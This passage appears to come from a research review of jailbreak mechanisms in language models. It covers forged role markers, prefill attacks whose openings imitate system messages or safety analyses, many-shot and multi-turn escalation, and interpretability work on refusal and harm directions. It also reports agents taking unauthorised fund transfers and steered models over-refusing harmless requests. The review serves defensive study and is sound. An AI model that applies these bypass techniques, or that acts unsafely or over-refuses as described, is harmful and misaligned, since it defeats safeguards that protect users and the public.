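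Edelman and colleagues tested this more directly by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen3.5-27B to identify who had sent a piece of text. They trained one copy on misleading wording and the other on imitation markers. Each did very well on new examples of the kind it was trained on. But training on imitation markers gave no protection against misleading wording. Training on misleading wording raised accuracy only slightly on a few kinds of imitation marker, to 36.2% at best, and gave no protection against imitations of Qwen's own format. A model that had learned to look for real special tokens would have passed both tests.

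A small artificial model suggests how this happens. Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer network on made-up conversations in which users, tools and assistants each favoured different tokens. The network first learned to identify the speaker from these tokens. When the researchers then trained it to resist messages with misleading content, it switched to using the nearest role word that seemed to open a message. This solved the training problem but made the network vulnerable to imitation markers, which had not fooled it before.

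IH-Challenge should do better than training on a fixed set of attacks, since its attacking model can search for new weaknesses. Guo and colleagues found improvements against unseen attacks, including one that inserted a fake system message. But they did not measure which role the model perceived, or move identical text between roles to see whether the model's behaviour changed. The model may have learned to track where text comes from, or only to recognise a wider range of attacks, and its remaining failures fit either explanation.

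### Marking the source of every token

Another remedy is to change the network's input so that every token carries its source. A model normally turns each token w into a list of numbers, its embedding E(w). With role embeddings, the application adds a second list R(s), which depends on the true source s:

x = E(w) + R(s).

An attacker who writes a web page can choose the words (w) but not the mark that shows their source (s). Every word of a forged message inside a tool result, including the word "user", would still carry the tool's mark. An ordinary role tag, by contrast, appears only once, at the start, and the model has to connect it to text that may be thousands of tokens away.

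Laddha et al. and Edelman et al. describe several versions of the idea. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2025) adds marks of this kind, and *ASIDE* (2026) rotates data embeddings to distinguish them from instruction embeddings. *The Illusion of Role Separation* proposes leaving gaps in the position numbers between messages. *Multi-stream LLMs* (2026) goes further and gives different roles separate streams.

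Edelman and colleagues note that studies of role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams found better resistance to injection but did not include tests with forged special tokens. Such tests matter because a permanent mark makes the true source of the text available, but the model must still learn to use it. If wording and structure predict the role just as well in training, the model may keep relying on them. To prevent this, training examples would have to combine the mark with misleading wording, imitation markers and unusual positions.

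The application always knows the true source of a text, so it can also compare that source with the role a probe detects. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on conversations made of random tokens, then flagged any tool output that the model seemed to treat as coming from a source other than the tool. The probes separated spoofed from clean text almost perfectly and did better than classifiers trained on actual injections. They also caught attacks that told the model to lie about who had written the text, which had defeated the simpler method of asking the model.

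*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the probes of Ye and colleagues to detect injections in a Qwen and a Gemma model. It had less success, with AUROC values from 0.63 to 0.82, but its test was exploratory and used a different set-up. The probes that Edelman and colleagues trained are more promising, but they can only detect text that the model attributes to the wrong source. They cannot detect a user's open request for something harmful, because the model correctly attributes that request to the user.

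## Answers that continue from text already in place

A model can correctly attribute a harmful request to its user and still comply because of how its answer begins. Each token it writes depends on all the text before it, including any part of the answer already there. A model that almost never starts a harmful answer may therefore finish one that someone else has started.

### Why the opening words matter

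The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens, the chain rule gives

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the chance that the model opens with agreement. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model asked for weapon instructions opens with a refusal 99% of the time and with agreement 1% of the time. If it opens with a refusal, it always keeps refusing. If it opens with agreement, it gives the instructions 95% of the time and switches to a refusal the other 5%.

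| Who writes the opening | Model refuses | Model gives the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 99.05% | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95% |
| Someone else, who agrees | 5% | 95% |

More training on ordinary refusals might cut the chance of an agreeable opening from 1% to 0.01%. The model would then give the instructions about once in 10,000 plain requests, so it would look a hundred times safer. With a supplied opening, it would still give them 95% of the time, because the training didn't change how it continues after an agreeable opening.

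### Where safety training changes a model

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real models came close to this pattern, which they call shallow safety alignment. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, which had gone through pretraining but no safety training. For 330 harmful instructions, they had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer. At each position k they gave both models the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer, and measured

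KL(π_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)),

which is how far the chat model's predictions for the next token departed from the base model's. The gap was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Further into a harmful answer, the chat models predicted the next word much as models without safety training did.

Another experiment suggests that a model has to learn very little to look safe. Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma one. Neither had learned to refuse, but both had learned in pretraining that people who write such an apology rarely follow it with instructions. Safety training that only made stock apologies more likely would therefore pass most ordinary tests. The chat models did depend on stock phrases.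 Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers then supplied the first words of the harmful answers to the Llama chat model. The attack success rate was 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, and 57.0% with forty. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, as the theory predicts. Even with forty tokens, the attack failed in about 43% of cases. Training may have had some effect later in the answer, but some of these failures were probably just poor answers, since even the base model gave harmful ones only 68.6% of the time.

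Ordinary training leaves this gap because it rarely includes harmful answers that are already under way. People who write example replies don't begin with bomb instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model opens with a refusal nearly every time, it almost never produces a half-finished harmful answer for the reward to penalise.

The same weakness helps explain some attacks in which the user never writes any of the answer. An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to a request. The search usually optimizes only for an agreeable opening, and the model writes the rest. Sampling many replies at unusual settings can also, by chance, produce one that doesn't open with a refusal. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the user told the model how to begin.

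### Supplied openings on current models

In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, published by the non-profit research institute FAR.AI on 9 November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They report that it complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests when the opening of its answer was supplied. The opening was the same short text each time, so an attacker would not have to adapt it to the request.

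FAR.AI had found much the same in May with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another Chinese developer. In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), the model blocked every direct request but complied 99.6% of the time when given an opening to continue. This is weaker evidence of shallow training than it appears, because the opening imitated a safety assessment that had already approved the request, and so combined continuation with forged reasoning. Two attacks that supplied no opening also worked 99.6% and 100% of the time. One invented a privileged user, and the other reused a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model. The model was vulnerable to so many kinds of attack that its failure under one of them does little to identify the cause.

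Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tested 50 models whose weights anyone can download, using 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They designed 23 kinds of opening for the model's answer and wrote five versions of each for every request. They counted an answer as a success only if two grading models both judged it seriously helpful for causing harm.

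Attackers who could try every opening succeeded on close to 100% of requests for nearly every model, but that figure allows 115 tries per request and counts any success. With the same number of tries and no opening, DeepSeek-R1 still produced a harmful answer to 83% of requests. The success rate of the single best kind of opening, with five tries, is more informative. It ranged from 74% to over 90% for five of the six large recent models the researchers examined most closely, and was about 32% for the sixth, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

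Some kinds of opening worked far better than others. These are averages over the six models:

| What the opening contained | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| An imitation of an internal system message or policy | 73.7% |
| An invented scholarly reference on the topic | 67.5% |
| The start of a sequence for the model to complete | 67.3% |
| Agreement that named the request | 47.1% |
| General agreement | 19.6% |

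An agreeable start is not enough, since openings that only expressed general agreement did not do well. Recent models have evidently become better at reversing course after such a start. The most effective opening also uses the authority of a system message, and an invented reference makes the answer look like scholarship. A supplied opening can therefore exploit several weaknesses at once.

Successful attacks are even harder to count in reasoning models. When Struppek and colleagues placed the opening at the start of the model's reasoning, several models wrote detailed harmful content there and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which is reasonable because someone running the model can read its reasoning. But the models did recover, though only after writing the harmful content, and grading only the final answers would have recorded these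 cases as refusals.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mostly went back to refusing while it reasoned. Openings placed in its reasoning succeeded on only 25% of requests, even when the attacker could try every kind. When the attack skipped the reasoning stage, the rate rose to at least 99%, so much of this model's resistance seems to depend on being able to reconsider as it reasons. Skipping the reasoning also lowered its score on a maths test by 10 to 54 percentage points, from 96.2%, which would matter for a harmful task that needed careful thought. But an opening that imitated the model's own safety analysis and declared the request safe succeeded 92.2% of the time and lowered the maths score by only 4.8 points.

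The study used automated graders and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Most of the requests asked for general information, so success on them doesn't show that supplying the start of an answer would get a model to complete a long technical task.

### Who can supply an opening

To supply an opening, an attacker has to write text in the assistant's turn, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can do it. Moonshot AI offers its model's 2.8 trillion weights for download on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, though running a model that size takes far more than a home computer. Some companies also let programmers supply an opening through their API, the interface that software uses to call a model. FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API.

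Pre-filling the start of a model's answer has legitimate uses for programmers, such as making the model answer in a fixed format. Qi and colleagues note that Anthropic offered the feature for Claude in 2024. OpenAI has chosen not to offer it, and Kien Do of TrendAI Research quotes one of its engineers telling a developer that there were "no plans to allow pre-fill".

A company that hosts its model can respond to a new attack by withdrawing the feature that lets users write the start of the assistant's turn, filtering the output or retraining the model. It can't do any of this to copies that people have already downloaded. Even without the feature, a user can still try to make the model write a bad opening by itself.

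### Long runs of examples

A prompt can make a model more likely to comply even when it contains none of the answer. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that the attack's effectiveness grew as a power law with the number of examples, up to hundreds. Ordinary safety fine-tuning increased the number of examples an attacker needed but did not change the exponent.

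One way to think about this is that the model's prediction averages over the kinds of conversation it might be in:

P(answer | context) = Σ_c P(c | context) · P(answer | c, context),

where c might be a conversation with a careful assistant or with one that answers everything. Each example shifts weight towards the second. If the odds of an assistant that answers everything began at one in a million and each example doubled them, 20 examples would bring them to about even. Real models don't follow such a neat rule, and nobody has shown that they carry out this calculation, but the formula makes clear why text that contains no argument can still change an answer.

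Many-shot jailbreaking seems to work much more by getting the model to continue a pattern than by persuading it. The examples in the prompt give no reason why the request is acceptable and put no pressure on the model. They could still work partly as social proof, by implying that answering such questions is normal in this conversation. Comparing them with a single sentence that states this norm would show how much of the effect depends on the pattern.

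### Facts about a character

A prompt can also contain facts that together suggest who is speaking, and none of them has to be harmful. A birthplace, a favourite composer and a few habits may be enough to identify one notorious person, and the model may then answer as that person would. In the formula above, c is now a character, and the facts raise the probability of a character who would not refuse.

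The clearest demonstration of this kind involved changing a model's weights. In 2025 researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 individually harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and it took on his persona more broadly. Facts in a prompt could have a similar effect, but the model's safety training would still be intact and would work against them, so the fine-tuning result doesn't directly apply to prompts.

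Role-play prompts that use a character who would comply don't rely on persuasion either. A bare list of facts is a purer case of continuation than most of these prompts, because it has no instruction to stay in character and no fictional frame.

### Escalation over several turns

Gradual escalation is harder to classify. The user begins with a general question and asks for slightly more after each answer. In a version that Microsoft researchers named Crescendo in 2024, the user keeps referring back to the model's replies. By the time the request is plainly harmful, the conversation already contains a series of compliant answers, and the request goes only slightly further than the last one.

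In the persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues, the commitment prompts were a short version of this, and they had the largest effect of the seven principles tested. Cialdini explains the effect in people by their wish to act consistently with what they have done before. A model can produce the same result without such a wish, because in most text an assistant that answered the last question is likely to answer the next.

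The model's own turns may carry special weight. Chen and colleagues found that a model was far more likely to adopt a false claim from its own reasoning than from an outside source. However, their experiments involved mathematics rather than refusal, and the claim was in the model's reasoning about the current problem, not in an earlier reply.

Escalation can also work by persuasion or concealment. The user may build up a justification over several messages, or divide the task so that no single message looks dangerous. A tester can help separate these explanations by replacing the model's earlier answers with refusals and keeping every user message the same. If the attack then fails, it relied largely on the model's answers, but if it still works, the user's messages probably mattered more.

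### Attention heads that pull in opposite directions

If continuation and refusal compete, separate parts of the network might support each. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They tested harmful requests with a short added phrase that invites the model to continue, placing the phrase either inside the user's message or just after it, where the model's answer begins. The models usually still refused when the phrase was inside the message, but both complied much more often when it came after.

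The researchers first used activations from the two versions to shortlist the attention heads most involved in the difference. They then set the output of each head to zero. If the attack succeeded more often without a head, they called it a safety head, and if it succeeded less often, a continuation head. Finally they multiplied the output of the heads by five. For Llama 2, the attack success rates on three sets of requests were:

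| Requests | Unchanged | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26% | 16% | 63% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58% | 16% | 92% |

The effects are large for so few heads. But the heads were labelled by how removing them affected the attack, so it is not very surprising that amplifying them had the opposite effect. The labels don't show what the heads normally do, and the safety heads' role differed between the models. Deng and colleagues asked each model to judge requests by reversing its usual replies, accepting the harmful ones and refusing the harmless ones. Removing Llama 2's safety heads cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5, removing them changed nothing, but amplifying them cut the share from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused when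 it should have given its judgement. These heads seem to help recognise harm in Llama 2 and to produce the refusal in Qwen2.5.

A defence follows from the competition. At each step the model runs three times: normally, with the safety heads amplified, and with the continuation heads amplified. The scores for the next token are then

z = z_normal + a · (z_safety − z_continuation),

where a sets the strength. On Qwen2.5 this lowered attack success from 36% to 9% on JailbreakBench and from 68% to 7% on MaliciousInstruct. Random heads in place of the chosen ones achieved only 30% and 67%. Because three runs per token are expensive, the researchers trained a copy of the model to imitate the result in a single run. The copy did slightly better still, at 8% and 5%, and kept almost all of its general ability.

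Deng and colleagues tested two small models, one of them from 2023, and stopped every answer after 32 tokens, too early to see whether the model would have gone on to refuse. They did not test long runs of examples, role-play or multi-turn conversations. Competition between heads is therefore well supported for one kind of supplied text but is only a hypothesis for the rest.

A model's activations may still indicate that an answer is harmful while the model continues it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn partway through an answer and examined the activations at those tokens. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart from these activations, and became easier to tell apart further into the answer. The signal was much weaker at the last ordinary word of the answer. Information about harm seems to be present throughout the answer,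 but easiest to detect at the tokens that usually determine how the model replies.

### Jailbreak text that stays in an agent's context

Everything in an agent's context can affect each of the many actions it takes during a task, so an early jailbreak may still matter after the system has warned the agent to be careful. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jailbreak Context Lingers* with eight open models on 192 simulated office and business tasks. Each task had one version in which the agent could take an unauthorised action, such as transferring funds, and a matching version in which that action was authorised.

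The researchers ran each task until just before a decision and saved its state. The agent then continued from that state twice, once after a neutral reminder to review the remaining work and once after a reminder to check safety and permissions as well. They did both runs with the jailbreak prompt still in the context and repeated them with a harmless prompt in its place.

Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action after both reminders in 85.7% of cases, while the newer Qwen3.6-27B did so in 1.0%. The safety reminder helped Gemma-3-12B the most, changing 19.3% of tasks from a failure or a violation to proper completion. It disrupted legitimate work the most in Mistral-Small-24B, which stopped completing 13.1% of the authorised tasks.

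These rates pool runs with and without the jailbreak text. They show that models differ greatly in how they respond to a warning, but not how much of the bad behaviour the lingering text caused. Qwen3-14B might take unauthorised actions even without that text. Comparing the two kinds of run would settle this, but the evidence there is less direct. The researchers measured how the safety reminder changed each model's internal state, with and without the jailbreak text. The difference between the two changes helped predict on which new tasks an agent would persist, with an AUROC of 0.702 for the best-predicted agent (0.5 is chance).

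The agent had taken only authorised steps up to the saved point, so it wasn't continuing a pattern of its own misconduct either. If the jailbreak text did matter, it probably acted as an instruction that the agent thought was still in force. That is closer to a failure to rank instructions than to the momentum of a half-written answer. An agent that had already made one forbidden transfer would be a better test of momentum.

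### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues' remedy gives a model the practice that ordinary refusal examples leave out. They took a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r, and trained the model to write the refusal directly after the harmful words. The join is abrupt, often in mid-sentence, and no human writer would produce it. The objective was to minimise

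α · E[−log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)],

where E is an average over the training examples. The first term rewards turning back. The second keeps the model's answers y′ to ordinary requests x′ as they were. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers set α to 0.2 and applied the method to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, with only 256 harmful examples.

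| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

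The trained model also now differed from the base model much further into harmful answers. In a test of general helpfulness, its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

The training examples contained no suffixes and no unusual sampling, so the fall in the last four rows supports the idea that those attacks rely on getting past the first few words. But the suffix attack still worked almost a fifth of the time, so either it exploited something besides a poor opening, or the model had not learned to recover from one reliably.

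Later work reaches a similar result without splicing in refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages on preferred and rejected answers, then measured how strongly each model suppressed the words of a harmful answer at every position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 2.7 times that of standard direct preference optimisation, and the models resisted supplied openings better. Another approach is consistency training that treats the supplied opening as the misleading cue.

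Recovery training may give a current model only limited protection against the attacks that now work best. Qi and colleagues tested it with plain harmful text that was similar to their training examples and no longer than them. The openings that Struppek and colleagues found most effective imitate system messages or scholarship, and a model that has learned to break off after the first step of a recipe might not recognise them as a reason to stop. Reasoning models also need to turn back during their reasoning, before they write out the harmful content. Qi and colleagues also did not measure whether their model had started to break off harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, such as a chemistry lesson or a crime scene in a novel.

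An attacker who controls the assistant's turn can also delete a refusal and try again. If each attempt had a 4.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 115 attempts would give a 99.5% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests however often someone asks. Still, a low success rate per attempt protects a service that can detect repeated attempts much better than it protects a downloaded copy.

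## What measurements inside the model can separate

A model's reply may not show whether the model failed to detect the harm in a request or detected it and complied anyway, so researchers have examined its activations. They have found separate signals for harm and for refusal, and different attacks affect them differently.

### Directions, probes and steering

A model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the activations at every token. To find a direction for harm, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They record its activations, h, at one layer and one token position, then subtract one average from the other:

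r = (mean of h on harmful prompts) − (mean of h on harmless prompts).

Suppose the activations at a token were just two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then r = (4, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the two sets. A new prompt's score is how far its activations extend along r, so a prompt with activations (4, 7) would score 4. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

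A probe does a similar job, but training sets the weight on each number to separate the two sets as accurately as possible. In *NeuroBreak*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a harmfulness probe for each layer on 3,600 prompts. Accuracy rose from 76% in the early layers to 93% in later ones. This shows that the later layers contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained similar classifiers to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts. They warn that a layer where the two are easy to tell apart does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

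Steering gives stronger evidence than probing because it changes the activations and keeps the prompt the same. Researchers can add a direction r to the activations h, giving h + r, or remove it, giving h − (r̂ · h) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. In the example above, removal turns (4, 7) into (0, 7). Any resulting change in the model's behaviour is caused by the intervention, whereas a probe might succeed because of anything that differs between the two sets of prompts. But steering can also push activations into states that no ordinary prompt produces, so the effect of steering along a direction may differ from what that direction normally does.

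### A direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They compared each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at the post-instruction tokens, the fixed text that a chat template puts between the user's instruction and the model's answer. This gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position. They kept the candidate that best prevented refusals when removed and best caused them when added, with little other effect on the model.

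The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token made the models refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to give the health benefits of yoga, saying that the information could be dangerous.

The effect varied with the model and the system prompt. On another set of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction raised Qwen 7B's rate of harmful answers from 7.0% to 79.2%. Llama 2 7B's rate rose from zero to 22.6% with its default system prompt, and was 79.9% after removal without that prompt. For Llama 2 70B, the rates after removal were 4.4% with the system prompt and 62.9% without it. The Llama 2 models could evidently still refuse without the direction when the system prompt was present.

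Later studies have found more than one refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for refusing requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. But steering along any of them had much the same effect, in that more refusals of harmful requests came with more over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all the kinds of refusal, with other features shaping the style of each.

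The 2024 experiment also left open what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect harm, refusal or both. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which studies the effect of a multiple-choice format, instead compares prompts a model refused with prompts it did not. This comparison measures refusal more directly, although the refused prompts may also have been more harmful on average.

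### A separate direction for harm

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying a model's mistakes. They collected harmful instructions that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, along with harmful ones that it refused and harmless ones that it answered. The activations for an answered harmful instruction should resemble those for refused harmful instructions if they reflect harm, and those for answered harmless instructions if they reflect refusal.

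The activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, regardless of what the model went on to do, and by whether the model refused at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template text. Zhao and colleagues took one direction from each position. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, so they were nearly unrelated. The result is sensitive to position, because among the neighbouring tokens they checked, only the last token of the instruction showed the grouping by harm.

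Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, so Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the directions by steering alone. They therefore followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This meant that a model that recognised harm had to respond with an agreeable word.

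| Instruction | Answer without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Added: Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtracted: No | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer as a changed judgement would. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the judgement, because the answer for harmless instructions stayed "No". But the refusal direction also produced "No" for harmful instructions, so it may just make negative words more likely. If so, this test can't show whether the judgement changed too.

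When *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader raised the related objection that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The author who replied agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level by eliciting words of refusal, and that it is uncertain whether models represent the idea of declining.

Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts. The refusal score was low overall, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some jailbreaks. In those cases, the model seems to have represented the request as harmful and complied anyway. They also found that the harmfulness direction varied more across types of risk than the refusal direction did. A score based on a single harmfulness direction could therefore be low for a kind of harm missing from the examples used to find that direction, even if the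 model represented the request as harmful.

### Three attacks on two signals

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals under specific attacks, both in the prompt and in the answer, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They estimated the prompt directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues. For answers, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens. The harmfulness direction was the difference in these activations between harmful and harmless answers, and the refusal direction was the difference between refusals and harmful answers.

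In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions for prompts overlapped most at around layer 12 and separated in the late layers, so how distinct the signals look depends on where one measures. At layer 27, where they were well separated, successful attacks left different patterns:

| Attack | What it does to the request | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
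|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model an unrestricted persona | High | Low | Strong |
| PAIR | Has another model rewrite it repeatedly | Low | High | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Presents it as a coding task | Low | Low | Weaker |

The DAN pattern fits a model that recognised the harm and complied anyway, and the CodeAttack pattern fits one that missed the harm. The PAIR pattern is harder to explain because the model complied despite the refusal signal. Refusal may require both signals, or the refusal direction may pick up some other property of the rewritten prompts.

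The pattern is less clear in Qwen. CodeAttack prompts again looked harmless, but at a late layer DAN and PAIR prompts scored moderately to highly on both signals. Elsewhere the paper reports negative harm scores for PAIR in both models. The table therefore describes Llama at one layer and may not apply to other models.

Chua and colleagues conclude that a model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it missed the harm in the prompt. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports a similar finding. But Chua and colleagues derived their direction for answers by comparing harmful text with harmless text, so a high score may only mean that the text is about a dangerous subject. They also plotted each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than they would at a fixed position.

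### Whether every jailbreak suppresses refusal

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* that jailbreaks work the same way, by removing the "refusal feature", the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on 400 harmful requests, using four attacks: adversarial suffixes, PAIR, AutoDAN (an automated search), and jailbreak templates written by people.

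For each attack, they measured how the average activations shifted from the plain requests to the successful jailbreaks. The shift pointed away from the refusal feature significantly more than expected by chance. They then reset the feature to its average value on the plain harmful requests while the model read the jailbreak prompt. This made all four attacks far less successful without reducing the quality of the models' text.

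The reset shows that restoring the feature is enough to stop these attacks. It is weaker evidence that the attacks worked by lowering the feature, because adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse almost anything, including a question about yoga. If restoring the feature to the same value also made the models refuse harmless requests, its success against jailbreaks would be little evidence of how those jailbreaks work.

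The refusal feature also doesn't separate recognising harm from refusing. Yu and colleagues describe it as a predictor of how harmful a request is, and they measured it at the last token of the user's turn, close to where Zhao and colleagues later found the harm signal. An attack that hid the harm and an attack on refusal would both lower this feature. This could reconcile Yu and colleagues' result for PAIR with that of Chua and colleagues, who found that PAIR lowered the harm signal in Llama but left the refusal signal high. The attacks all make the model's activations more like those for harmless requests, but this could mean either that the model fails to recognise harm or that it recognises harm and doesn't refuse.

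*NeuroBreak* offers evidence for at least two pathways. Zhang and colleagues built a visual tool for inspecting neurons, which they define as single rows of a model's weight matrices. To find neurons that help a model resist jailbreaks, they multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on a safe reply, which estimates how much the reply depends on that weight. They kept the neurons with the highest totals, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

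In a case study with Llama 3 8B, a security researcher used the tool to disable the neurons that helped the model resist AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method. This weakened the model's defence against human-written jailbreaks and GPT-Fuzzer, another automated method, much more than its defence against the TAP attack. AutoDAN, GPT-Fuzzer and the human-written jailbreaks all put a template in front of the original request, while TAP rewrites the request itself. Resistance to templates therefore seems to depend on neurons that matter less for resisting rewritten requests.

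This was an exploratory session by one expert on one model, with 100 prompts per attack, and the expert came up with the explanation after seeing the result. It does not show whether rewriting hides the harm or gets past refusal in some other way. In a second session with the same model, disabling neurons that seemed to suppress harm lowered the model's safety score from 0.6 to 0.2, but disabling neurons that seemed to promote harm also lowered it, to 0.5. The expert concluded that some of the apparently harmful neurons help activate safety neurons in later layers, so a neuron's label may not reliably predict its effect.

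These studies make it unlikely that all jailbreaks suppress refusal while leaving the model's recognition of harm intact. Persona attacks seem to work this way in some models, but requests disguised as code seem to prevent the model from recognizing the harm. How a jailbreak works can also depend on the model, as Deng and colleagues found with the safety heads of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

### Models retrained to comply

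Researchers can compare models that are equally unsafe for different reasons by changing the models' weights instead of attacking them with prompts. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) altered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in three ways: training them to imitate harmful answers, rewarding harmful answers in reinforcement learning, and removing a refusal direction from the weights. All three methods made the models comply with nearly every harmful request.

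The researchers then asked each model whether the same requests broke safety policies, called for a refusal or sought usable harmful guidance. Models trained by reinforcement learning judged the requests about as well as the original models did, but still carried out the requests when asked. Models trained by imitation largely lost the ability to judge them. Removing the refusal direction made Qwen's judgements worse but barely affected Llama's.

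Kabir and Tiganj next told the models to think about safety before answering, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5:

| Model | Retraining | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Imitation | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | 4.9 | 2.5 |

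The paper concludes that reflection works when a model can still recognise harm. The Qwen results support this, but in Llama the instruction to reflect helped the imitation-trained model just as much, even though that model had largely lost the ability to judge requests.

Restoring the original refusal direction largely repaired the models that had lost only that direction, partly repaired those trained by reinforcement learning, and did nothing for those trained by imitation. So a model may fail to refuse because it lacks the refusal signal, or because the signal no longer controls its behavior.

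Kabir and Tiganj's results for imitation training seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal harm signal. Zhao and colleagues measured activations, while Kabir and Tiganj asked for a stated judgement, and a model could keep the signal but lose the ability to report it. Imitation training also cut Llama's score on a maths test from 76.9% to 2.4% in Kabir and Tiganj's experiment, so that model may have become too damaged to answer questions about safety reliably. They did not fully match the amount of training across methods or repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of the difference between methods may come from the settings they chose.

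### Training a model to refuse without the usual signal

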